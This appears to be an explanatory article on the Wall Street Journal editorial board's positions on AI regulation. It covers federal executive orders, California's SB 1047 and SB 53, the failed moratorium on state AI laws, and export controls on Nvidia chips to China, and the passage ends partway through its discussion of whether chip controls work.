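# The Wall Street Journal Editorial Board on AI Regulation

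## The editorial board and its objections to federal AI rules

The Wall Street Journal is an American daily newspaper, founded in 1889, that focuses on business and finance and has about 4.5 million subscribers. Its editorial board, a group of opinion staff, writes unsigned editorials that state the paper's institutional view. Since 2023 the board has written about AI regulation, including state bills such as California's SB 1047, federal limits on selling chips and models abroad, and the campaign for regulation led by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

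Paul Gigot, who won a Pulitzer Prize for commentary in 2000, edits the page. The board sums up its creed as "free markets and free people" and traces it to two documents of 1776, the Declaration of Independence and Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. William Grimes, a former editor, explained in 1951 that the page opposed infringements on individual rights whether they came from private monopoly, union monopoly or an overgrown government. Because the creed opposes private monopoly as well as overgrown government, the board can object to AI rules both for giving officials too much power and for protecting the biggest companies from their rivals. The creed does not commit the board to supporting any president. In 2025 the board criticized the Trump administration over student visas and called its deportation campaign excessive.

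### Editorials, op-eds and the paper's owner

The Journal's opinion pages carry editorials, signed columns by staff writers, and op-eds, which are signed articles by outside contributors. Only the editorials represent the board's views. Gigot made part of this distinction in August 2026, after critics objected to an op-ed that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with the help of AI. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reported that Gigot bars the opinion staff from letting AI draft a column or an editorial, but judges outside contributors by the argument that the author "makes and stands behind." An op-ed in the Journal therefore shows that the editors thought its argument worth hearing, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

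The Journal's editorial board and its columnists can differ widely on AI on a single day. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the Journal's opinion pages on the site Newsroom America, lists for October 2 an editorial approving of President Trump's instincts on AI. It also lists a column in which Peggy Noonan granted that people who warn about AI are "weirdos" but said that all that matters is who is right.

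The newsroom is even more removed from the editorial board, so a Journal news story about AI regulation doesn't show what the board thinks of it. In July 2020 more than 280 Journal journalists and other staff of Dow Jones, the paper's publisher, wrote to complain that opinion articles often made assertions that the paper's reporting contradicted. The board answered that its pages "won't wilt under cancel-culture pressure."

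News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, has a financial interest in AI. In May 2024 it signed a multiyear agreement that lets OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use articles from the Journal and other News Corp papers. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That October, Dow Jones and the New York Post sued the AI search company Perplexity for copyright infringement. News Corp benefits when AI companies that license its articles prosper, but it also benefits from strict copyright enforcement against those that don't pay. Neither interest clearly implies a position on safety testing. It is unclear whether the board's editorials on AI consistently disclose the OpenAI agreement.

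Three terms recur in these disputes. Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, as the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025 was meant to do. Export controls are federal limits on supplying chips, models or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Skeptics often suspect AI executives of seeking this when they call for rules.

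### What the Biden AI order required

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the federal government's first broad attempt to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its strictest requirements were in Section 4.2, which, according to Lawfare, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on two groups. Companies that were training, or planning to train, very powerful models had to describe that work, explain how they protected the finished models from theft, and share their safety test results. Companies and individuals with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

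The order's duties applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) over the whole training run, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26. No company had trained a model on that scale when Biden signed the order, as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond pointed out at the time.

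An executive order cannot create new law, so the White House needed an existing statute to make the duties compulsory. It chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, reported on the day Biden signed the order that the act made sharing test results binding.

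Most of the executive order was milder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read all of it, concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded reports, "almost entirely from within the government." The energy secretary, for instance, had to develop ways of testing whether models could contribute to nuclear threats. The order did not require a license to train or release a model, create new liability for harm, or make companies disclose their training data.

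### The free-market case against it, and the reply

No known editorial gives the board's verdict on the Biden AI order, and inferring one from the board's creed would be a mistake. Other writers with similar premises did publish objections. Their arguments can't be attributed to the board, but they show the free-market case as it stood in the autumn of 2023.

The legal objection concerned the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* argued that the act exists to prevent shortages in wars and emergencies, and that the administration was stretching a rarely used and coercive provision to build a regulatory scheme Congress had never voted on. Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'* went further and called the whole order federal central planning for AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who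 favored some regulation, disliked the use of the act because he thought it made officials view a general technology in terms of security.

It is hard to call a duty to file reports "central planning." The narrower objection, about the reach of the Act, is stronger. The Act does let the government demand information from industry, and the Commerce Department has long used that power to survey defense suppliers. But it is unclear whether the power covers a standing duty to report safety tests on a mostly civilian product. The question was still open in January 2025, when *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief, examined how a president could lawfully apply the Act to AI. The order ended before any court settled the matter.

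The threshold covered no existing model, so critics had to base their objections about cost on its future effects. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz's companion post of collected responses, includes Ng's argument that as computing power grows, a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies with no compliance staff, and that reporting requirements tend to grow heavier over time. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of technology regulation, expected agencies to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime" while Congress did not act. Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* objected to regulatory capture and to a premature political solution to technical problems that nobody yet understood.

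Of these objections, regulatory capture fits the order least well. The threshold was so high that only a handful of very rich companies could reach it, so the burden fell on the incumbents and spared everyone else. A captured regulator would be expected to do the opposite. The charge is plausible only if Ng was right that the threshold would stay fixed while computing got cheaper. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who favor openness in AI, examined the order for threats to open research and judged it good news on balance, largely because it contained no licensing requirement.

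Mowshowitz, who supported the order, partly accepted the slippery-slope argument, writing that regulation often does ratchet upward and that this does great harm elsewhere in the economy. But Mowshowitz replied that a company able to pay for 10^26 operations can afford to fill in a form, and that opponents were offering no alternative except doing nothing. In Scientific American, an expert who also supported the order described it as not much of a regulation in itself but a "big lead-in to regulation," because officials must understand a technology before they can write rules for it. Supporters and critics therefore largely agreed about where the order might lead, but disagreed about whether that would be good.

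The last objection concerned what regulators can know. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* argued that the order overestimated how well officials can anticipate a fast-moving technology and ignored developers beyond the reach of American law. Ng and Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, had a similar concern and favored regulating applications such as medical software and self-driving cars, where the harm is visible, while leaving the underlying models alone. Fan gave the example of a robot dog with a gun, guided by a small image-recognition model, which would be deadly but would need a tiny fraction of the computation that triggers a report.

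Hammond saw the same ignorance as a reason to use the threshold. Nobody can list in advance the dangerous uses of a general-purpose system whose abilities emerge during training, so a rule based on particular uses will miss some of them. With a computation threshold, officials can identify the few projects to watch without having to predict much, and Hammond considered that the light-touch option. Mowshowitz added that policing applications would be more intrusive, because somebody would have to check what users ask of every capable model, and would fail altogether for models that anyone can download and modify.

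On Section 4.2, the defenders have the stronger argument, because a lack of knowledge is a poor reason to refuse information. Fan's robot dog shows that the threshold misses some dangers, but that is a reason to add rules on weapons rather than to drop the reports. The objection is stronger against the parts of the order that told agencies to write guidelines and standards, because officials did have to guess what good practice would look like. Vivek Chilukuri, who praised the order as the administration's strongest effort yet, also warned of an acute shortage of AI expertise in government, and Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, found experts unsure how the order would work in practice.

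President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after less than fifteen months. By then the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from leading developers. In September 2024 it proposed making those reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. A new AI Safety Institute inside the department had signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. The government had blocked no model. This record contradicts predictions of immediate damage, but it provides little evidence about the ratchet that Ng and Thierer feared, which would take years to develop. It also gives the order's defenders few achievements to cite.

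### President Trump's own measures

Federal interest in testing continued after the revocation. In May 2026, Trump prepared an AI order but withdrew it before signing, saying it "could've been a blocker" to American development. On June 2, he signed a less ambitious order. It directs agencies to strengthen defenses against advanced AI systems and sets up a voluntary framework for companies to share frontier models with the government before public release. It also states that it must not be read as a mandate for licensing or preclearance.

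According to a critical opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), a task force of several agencies uses classified criteria to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models." A company with such a model may then submit it to the Treasury Department for a confidential 30-day review. The piece rejects the claim that this is a compromise between safety and innovation.

Biden's AI order required companies to report but left the testing to them. Trump's June order is voluntary, but a company that takes part gives officials the model itself for a month before release. An objection to legal compulsion therefore applies only to Biden's order. Objections about delay or the competence of officials apply at least as well to Trump's, provided that companies feel unable to refuse.

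The board's opinion of these two orders is not established. The Journal article most likely to be mistaken for the board's view is a June 9, 2026, op-ed by Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution and a former undersecretary of energy for science. In *The White House Unblocks AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that Trump was right to pull the May order and that the June order is better but still reflects confused thinking. Koonin accepts rules on how people use AI, in hiring or medical devices for example, but objects to rules on the development of more capable systems. Koonin argues that such rules would be harder to enforce than nuclear limits, because inspectors can find a centrifuge, but an AI laboratory gives off no radiation and a finished model can be copied in seconds. Koonin also argues that countries abandon agreements once they feel the costs, as they did with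 the Kyoto and Paris climate accords, and that limits that bind American companies while Chinese ones ignore them amount to "a strategic abdication." In Koonin's view, restraint would also mean giving up better cancer diagnostics and faster drug discovery, which no politician could defend for long.

Koonin's point about verification is weaker than it looks. "A bedroom or a bunker" may be enough to run or adapt a copied model, but training a new one at the frontier takes thousands of specialized chips and a large supply of electricity, which an inspector could find. Training methods that need fewer chips and less electricity would weaken this objection over time. Koonin's point about China is more serious and does not depend on the one about verification. Koonin nonetheless welcomed the voluntary sharing of models with government evaluators as a way to create accountability without pretending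 to control development worldwide.

On September 29, 2026, Trump gathered technology executives to sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

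Within days, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

According to *Media Monitor*, a board editorial in the week of the signing credited Trump with the right instincts on AI and with understanding the risks if Chinese models come to dominate. The digest does not mention the Accord, so the praise cannot count as an endorsement of self-policing or of any particular clause. The reason given is rivalry with China, which supports light rules only if testing or reporting would slow American companies enough to make them lose their lead. That is at least arguable for a 30-day review, but it would have been much harder to show for the reports that Biden required.

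## State AI laws and the case for one federal rule

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, soon reused the Biden AI order's threshold of 10^26 operations but would have imposed much heavier duties. It would have required developers of frontier models to plan against catastrophes and made them accountable to the state's attorney general if they were careless. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, after lobbying so intense that Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system," a remark that *California's AI Act Vetoed* quotes. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

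The Journal editorial board's view of SB 1047 is unclear, as is whether it supports federal preemption of state AI laws. The closest it came to addressing either question was a September 2026 editorial about AI executives who had called for a slowdown. According to Newsroom America's *WSJ Opinion Roundup Touches on AI Regulation* (2026), the board acknowledged reason for caution but warned that regulatory overreaction has its own downsides. That warning could apply to Congress as easily as to California. The detailed case against state AI laws comes from other writers, many of whom share the board's free-market premises.

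### What SB 1047 required

The final text covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted a covered model became responsible for the new version if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the cost minimums.

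Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and then take reasonable care to prevent it. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to vet their customers.

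Lawmakers softened the bill's enforcement late in the process. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, earlier drafts created a new state division to issue guidance and receive certifications from developers. The amended bill gave enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek damages, court orders and, in limited circumstances such as actual harm to people or property, civil penalties. A first penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, so the maximum would be at least $10 million for any covered model. Later penalties could reach 30 percent.

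### The veto and the Los Angeles Times

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill regulated models by size. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes his argument that this could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

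These two complaints are in tension. The first implies that the bill covered too few models, and the second that it covered too much of what large models do. A rule based on uses would address both, but it would reach far more companies. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes the protocol fairly, but it leaves out the audits and the liability for carelessness.

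In his veto message, Newsom wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress failed to act, according to San Jose Inside's *Newsom Vetoes California’s Bold Bid to Regulate AI*. Opponents of state AI laws can therefore cite him against this bill, but not in support of leaving AI rules to the federal government alone.

The Los Angeles Times editorial board had backed SB 1047. Its August 22 editorial, *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), compared the release of ChatGPT to a starter pistol that set technology companies racing, and described growing alarm among people who work on AI. The board considered it dangerous to wait for Washington because the technology was moving faster than anyone had expected. Free-market critics saw that speed as a reason to hold off, because they were concerned about the harm of writing rules too early. The paper's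 news report on the veto, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), lists Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's other supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi among its opponents.

### Do the objections fit the final text?

Opponents said that SB 1047 would stifle innovation. If they meant that it would burden startups, the final text largely resolved the problem, because a company that could not spend $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on adapting one, would have had no duties as a developer. The cost minimum also addressed Andrew Ng's objection to fixed computing thresholds, because the bill would have stopped covering a model once it became cheap to train.

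The charge of bureaucracy fit the early drafts better than the bill that reached Newsom, but that bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and let an agency change the computing thresholds without another legislative vote. Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the bill, since OpenAI and Meta, two of the companies it would have regulated, both fought it.

The American Spectator's opinion column *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now* singled out the duty to build in a full shutdown before training starts. Critics feared that this would stop developers from publishing models for anyone to download, since nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The final text required shutdown only of models and copies that the developer controlled. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that others would not use its model for mass harm, and users can strip the safeguards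 from a model they have downloaded. The most persuasive objection to the final bill is that it was hard to predict how much care a court would have demanded from a company such as Meta, which published its models in this way.

### How one state can regulate the whole country

A developer normally trains a frontier model once and sells access to it everywhere. It cannot cheaply train a separate version for California, and it will rarely give up the state's customers, so a California rule on training also governs the product used in other states such as Texas and Ohio, where voters have no say in the rule. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described a familiar pattern in which California acts, companies adapt and Congress fails to agree.

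The second complaint is about the number of regimes. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants in many states may need different notices, audits and records in each. For a small company, the legal work of finding out which laws apply can cost more than complying with any one of them. Supporters of a single federal rule often cite the total number of bills first. Bloomberg's editorial *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025) counted some 600 AI-related bills in 2024, and R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* put the number at 1,000 the following year. But most bills die. Just Security, which opposes preemption, counted nearly 100 measures across 38 states, and many state AI laws concern narrow matters such as faked images of candidates. The R Street article itself called most of California's bills manageable for the industry.

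These two complaints apply to different laws. If every developer follows California's rules nationwide, the country has one rule in practice, and the problem is that California wrote it. Fifty conflicting rules are a danger mainly for laws on the use of AI, where the states differ more and the affected businesses are smaller. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replied that AI companies already cope with differing rules, and that states are useful for trying out policies. The reply is convincing for companies that operate worldwide, but less so for a regional employer or a ten-person startup.

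Free-market conservatives usually like federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, because it limits the national government and lets states compete. Those who want an exception for AI rely on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argued that lawmakers at every level should enforce existing laws instead of singling out AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas compared a ban on state AI laws to the internet tax moratorium of the 1990s, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said that "AI doesn't understand state borders," according to the law firm Jones Walker.

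This argument is persuasive for rules on training AI, because a state that sets them also imposes them on the others. It is much weaker for rules on how a state's own landlords, schools and employers use AI. Those activities are local even if the software comes from elsewhere, and states ordinarily regulate them.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explained that the moratorium would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

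The Senate could pass a budget bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions concerned the budget. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to new federal money for broadband. According to LawAI, supporters also renamed it a "temporary pause," added exceptions and cut it from ten years to five. The five-year version was a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It exempted laws on matters such as child safety and the use of people's likenesses, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version" in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

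Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to strip the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, as the committee announced in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the provision once they had clearly lost. But Republicans were divided. Another committee statement reported that 17 Republican governors had written to the Senate against the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "constitutional kryptonite" and wanted states to be free to try different approaches. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), from Blackburn's office, presented the moratorium's defeat as a victory for children, creators and conservatives.

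Some Democrats took the other side, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* reported that he wanted Congress to preempt state laws for several years while it worked out a national policy. Polis had signed a broad state AI law in 2024, with misgivings.

The moratorium's greatest weakness was that it came with no federal rules. LawAI concluded that it would have nearly eliminated targeted state regulation "and replaced it with nothing." The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found much of the debate confused, because preemption usually means replacing state rules with a federal one. It judged universal preemption unnecessary for now and suggested that Congress begin with national security risks.

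Supporters could answer that "nothing" was too strong, because the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. A state could still have prosecuted a fraud or sued over a defective product that involved AI. That answer works for familiar harms, but not for duties that no general law contains, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting a dangerous incident before anyone has been hurt. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America's digest of an MIT Technology Review article, regulators facing a string of cyberattacks by AI agents relied on consumer protection statutes and lawsuits because state AI laws had gaps. Officials could use these general laws, but mainly after the damage had occurred.

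### SB 53 as a test

A year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor also written by Wiener and supported by Anthropic. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, presented the law as a way to build public trust while the industry kept innovating. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. It has no shutdown or audit requirement and creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

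Critics predicted harm from this version too. The R Street Institute expected it to expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quoted an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who wrote that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm." According to The Week's *Trump vs. states*, Michael Solon wrote in the New York Post that California required all AI models to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" or face a $1 million fine.

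Solon's description is wrong. In SB 53 those four adjectives describe the aims of a planned public computing cluster, not a standard for private models. The law's main publication duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fear about trade secrets also has little basis in the text, which lets companies redact them before publishing. The complaint about paperwork is accurate, but the law is meant to give warning of a catastrophe, and it could not do that if it applied only after tangible harm.

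SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have continued to release frontier models since. This is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions about state transparency rules. SB 1047 could still have done harm, because SB 53 left out the provisions that worried developers most. The benefits of SB 53 may not be large either, since the leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily.

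SB 53 also partly tests the patchwork argument. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that state bills on frontier models could either produce the patchwork that the moratorium's supporters feared or converge on principles that a national standard could adopt. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Wiener now offers the California law as a model for Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Laws on the use of AI have converged less. *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a revised one and Connecticut adopted a law covering several uses.

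### The December 2025 order

With Congress deadlocked, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with rules the administration considered too burdensome. Trump argued that companies could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something," though neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a company to get approval for a model.

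Other editorial pages welcomed the idea of national rules. A week before the order, Bloomberg asked whether it was wise to put 50 statehouses in charge of AI. Denver Gazette's *A presidential reprieve from Colorado’s bungled AI law* (2025) thanked Trump for blocking the states from imposing their own regulations. The order did not block the states, because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. Solon supported the order but called it a "jerry-rigged solution at best" because the power over interstate commerce belongs to Congress. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, denounced the order as federal overreach that let technology companies "run wild."

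The task force had an early success in Colorado. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. The case shows that federal pressure can work on a state that already doubts its own law, but it is much weaker evidence of how a state willing to fight would respond.

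The order did not deter most states. Six months later, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were increasingly regulating AI, with narrower bills on children's use of chatbots, AI in the workplace and catastrophe prevention. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president. An agency's rules can override state law, but only where Congress has given the agency that power.

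### A bar on state laws or a federal standard

In a 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws and set "a minimally burdensome national standard." Levy reported that Congress had stalled by June.

Supporters of preemption disagree about what should replace the state laws. Bloomberg's editorial called for a single rule book, and Polis wanted a pause while Congress wrote one, while the Reason Foundation saw no need for AI-specific rules at any level. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI order* argued that Congress should do little beyond limited preemption, because federal provisions could "prove worse than some state interventions." A bad federal law is also harder for a company to escape than a bad state law, since the company can leave the state.

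It is unclear which approach the Journal's board would choose. Its creed could support a simple bar on state laws, a light federal standard that gives businesses one predictable set of rules, or even leaving the states alone as a check on Washington.

The defeat of the moratorium suggests that a bill that only bars state AI laws cannot pass, so any bill that overrides them will probably have to include federal duties as well. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw an opportunity for such a bill after the November elections. Londono wrote that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but their bills would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, and that this could push both sides toward a modest law.

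## Export controls on chips and models

The Journal's editorial board supports controls on chip exports to China, objects to President Trump's loosening of them, and objects separately to the government taking a share of the sales. A free-market editorial page would normally oppose such controls because they stop American companies from selling to willing foreign buyers. But the board also regards China as a dangerous adversary, and advanced AI chips have military as well as commercial uses. The board has stated its position on chips for China at length, which it has not done for SB 1047 or the Biden AI order.

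### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, its final month in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Earlier controls mainly targeted China, and Chinese companies could get around them by buying or renting chips in other countries. The new rule's three tiers would have placed few limits on eighteen close allies, kept China and other adversaries cut off, and imposed a complex set of caps on about 150 countries in between. AI companies would also have needed licenses to send model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to many countries, according to a Journal news report excerpted in Law in Action's *The Battle to Block Access to AI*.

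Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the caps would reduce demand for American chips and push the middle tier to build computing systems without them. The Trump administration's Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal on May 12, 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) reported. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation," according to PBS's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

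No known editorial discusses the diffusion rule by name. The closest is a Journal opinion article quoted in *Murdoch Paper Shreds Trump for Defense of Fallen Tech Boss* (Forster, 2026). It blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for rolling back Biden's limits in 2025, saying the rollback "allowed Chinese AI companies to access Nvidia's top-line chips" through intermediaries. Those limits were probably the diffusion rule, which dealt with sales through other countries, while the administration's other relaxations that year concerned direct sales to China. Forster credits the article only to "the Journal," so it is probably, but not certainly, an editorial. Blaming the repeal for leaks to China also doesn't imply support for caps on sales to 150 other countries.

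### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 over national security concerns, then reversed itself in July, according to The Flip Side's *AI Chips and China* (2025). A comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD went through the same reversal. In August Trump announced that, as a condition, the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from the Chinese sales. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down to 15, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Trump also called the H20 "obsolete."

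The board attacked the payment in an editorial that appears to date from that August. Raw Story's *'It’s not pretty'* quotes the board calling the arrangement "another step toward government control of private business." The board also suggested that chipmakers might care more about selling in China than about "the legal principle that the government can’t willy-nilly shake down companies." The quoted passages don't address whether the H20 should have gone to China at all.

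The legal complaint is strong. Fortune (2025) found no earlier case of the federal government claiming a percentage of export revenue in exchange for market access. The Cato Institute cited the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Two weeks after Trump confirmed the deal, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation, according to another Fortune (2025) report.

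The payment also makes the security policy harder to defend. If the H20 would help the Chinese military, taking a 15 percent cut does not reduce the danger. If it would not, the government had no security reason to hold up the sale.

### The H200 and the board's fullest argument

In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the sales. This time the board objected to lifting the control as well as to the payment. The Wall Street Journal's December 10 editorial *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025) said the Indians got a better deal when they sold Manhattan.

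The board argued that the United States leads in AI largely because it has more computing power. By most estimates, it wrote, China's best chips were 18 to 24 months behind Nvidia's, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, was struggling to make chips good enough to train advanced models. President Xi Jinping wanted Nvidia's H200 chips so that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers could catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Daily Beast misread this gap of 18 to 24 months as a forecast of when China might take the lead.

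Supporters said the sales would keep China's AI developers dependent on American chips and slow the country's effort to develop its own. The board called this "their best argument" but replied that Beijing was subsidizing its chipmakers to end that dependence. It said China could buy H200s now and order its companies to switch once domestic chips were good enough. The board conceded that smugglers were evading the controls, but it thought the controls had worked well enough that Xi still badly wanted the chips.

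The board also argued that American developers were short of computing power, and that selling chips to China would leave less for them, especially for startups. CSIS's *Export Controls* describes analysts' similar concern that Nvidia would divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The board's argument is odd for a free-market page. It would apply equally to chips sold to France or Japan, and the usual market answer to a shortage is to let buyers bid. It is persuasive only if the buyer is a dangerous rival, so it depends on the security argument.

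The board wrote of the payment that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and that Trump was trading national security for "pennies on the dollar." In retrospect, it was a little kinder to the H20 deal, writing that the administration had at least claimed then that China would ease its limits on rare-earth magnets in return, although Beijing tightened its rare-earth controls again in October. That comparison suggests the board might tolerate some sales if China made a real concession in return.

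The administration saw Huawei differently. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), Trump concluded that the sales carried a lower risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Both descriptions of Huawei can be true, because a company can match a rival's system by connecting a larger number of weaker chips. The number of chips China can make then matters most, and a comparison of single systems doesn't show it. The board's complaint that Trump was selling the H200 "without strings" also needs some qualification, because CSIS reports that the Commerce Department has been approving licenses case by case.

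### Do chip controls work?

The Journal has also published outside contributors on both sides of this dispute. In a July 2025 op-ed, "Don't Surrender China's AI Market," Aaron Ginn argued that selling H20s would make Beijing reliant on Washington for a critical technology. Michael Sobolik replied in "Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling" that supporters of the sales were ignoring decades of experience. The board's December editorial took the same side as Sobolik.

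The strongest evidence against controls is that China's chip program sped up after they began. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* found that the Biden controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" the country's drive for self-reliance. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies toward local suppliers. He points to the $47 billion semiconductor fund that China's government launched in May 2024, and to Beijing's efforts to discourage its companies from buying Nvidia chips. He also sees commercial motives behind the controls, since frontier AI laboratories want protection from Chinese competitors. Anthropic, for example, has lobbied for the controls.

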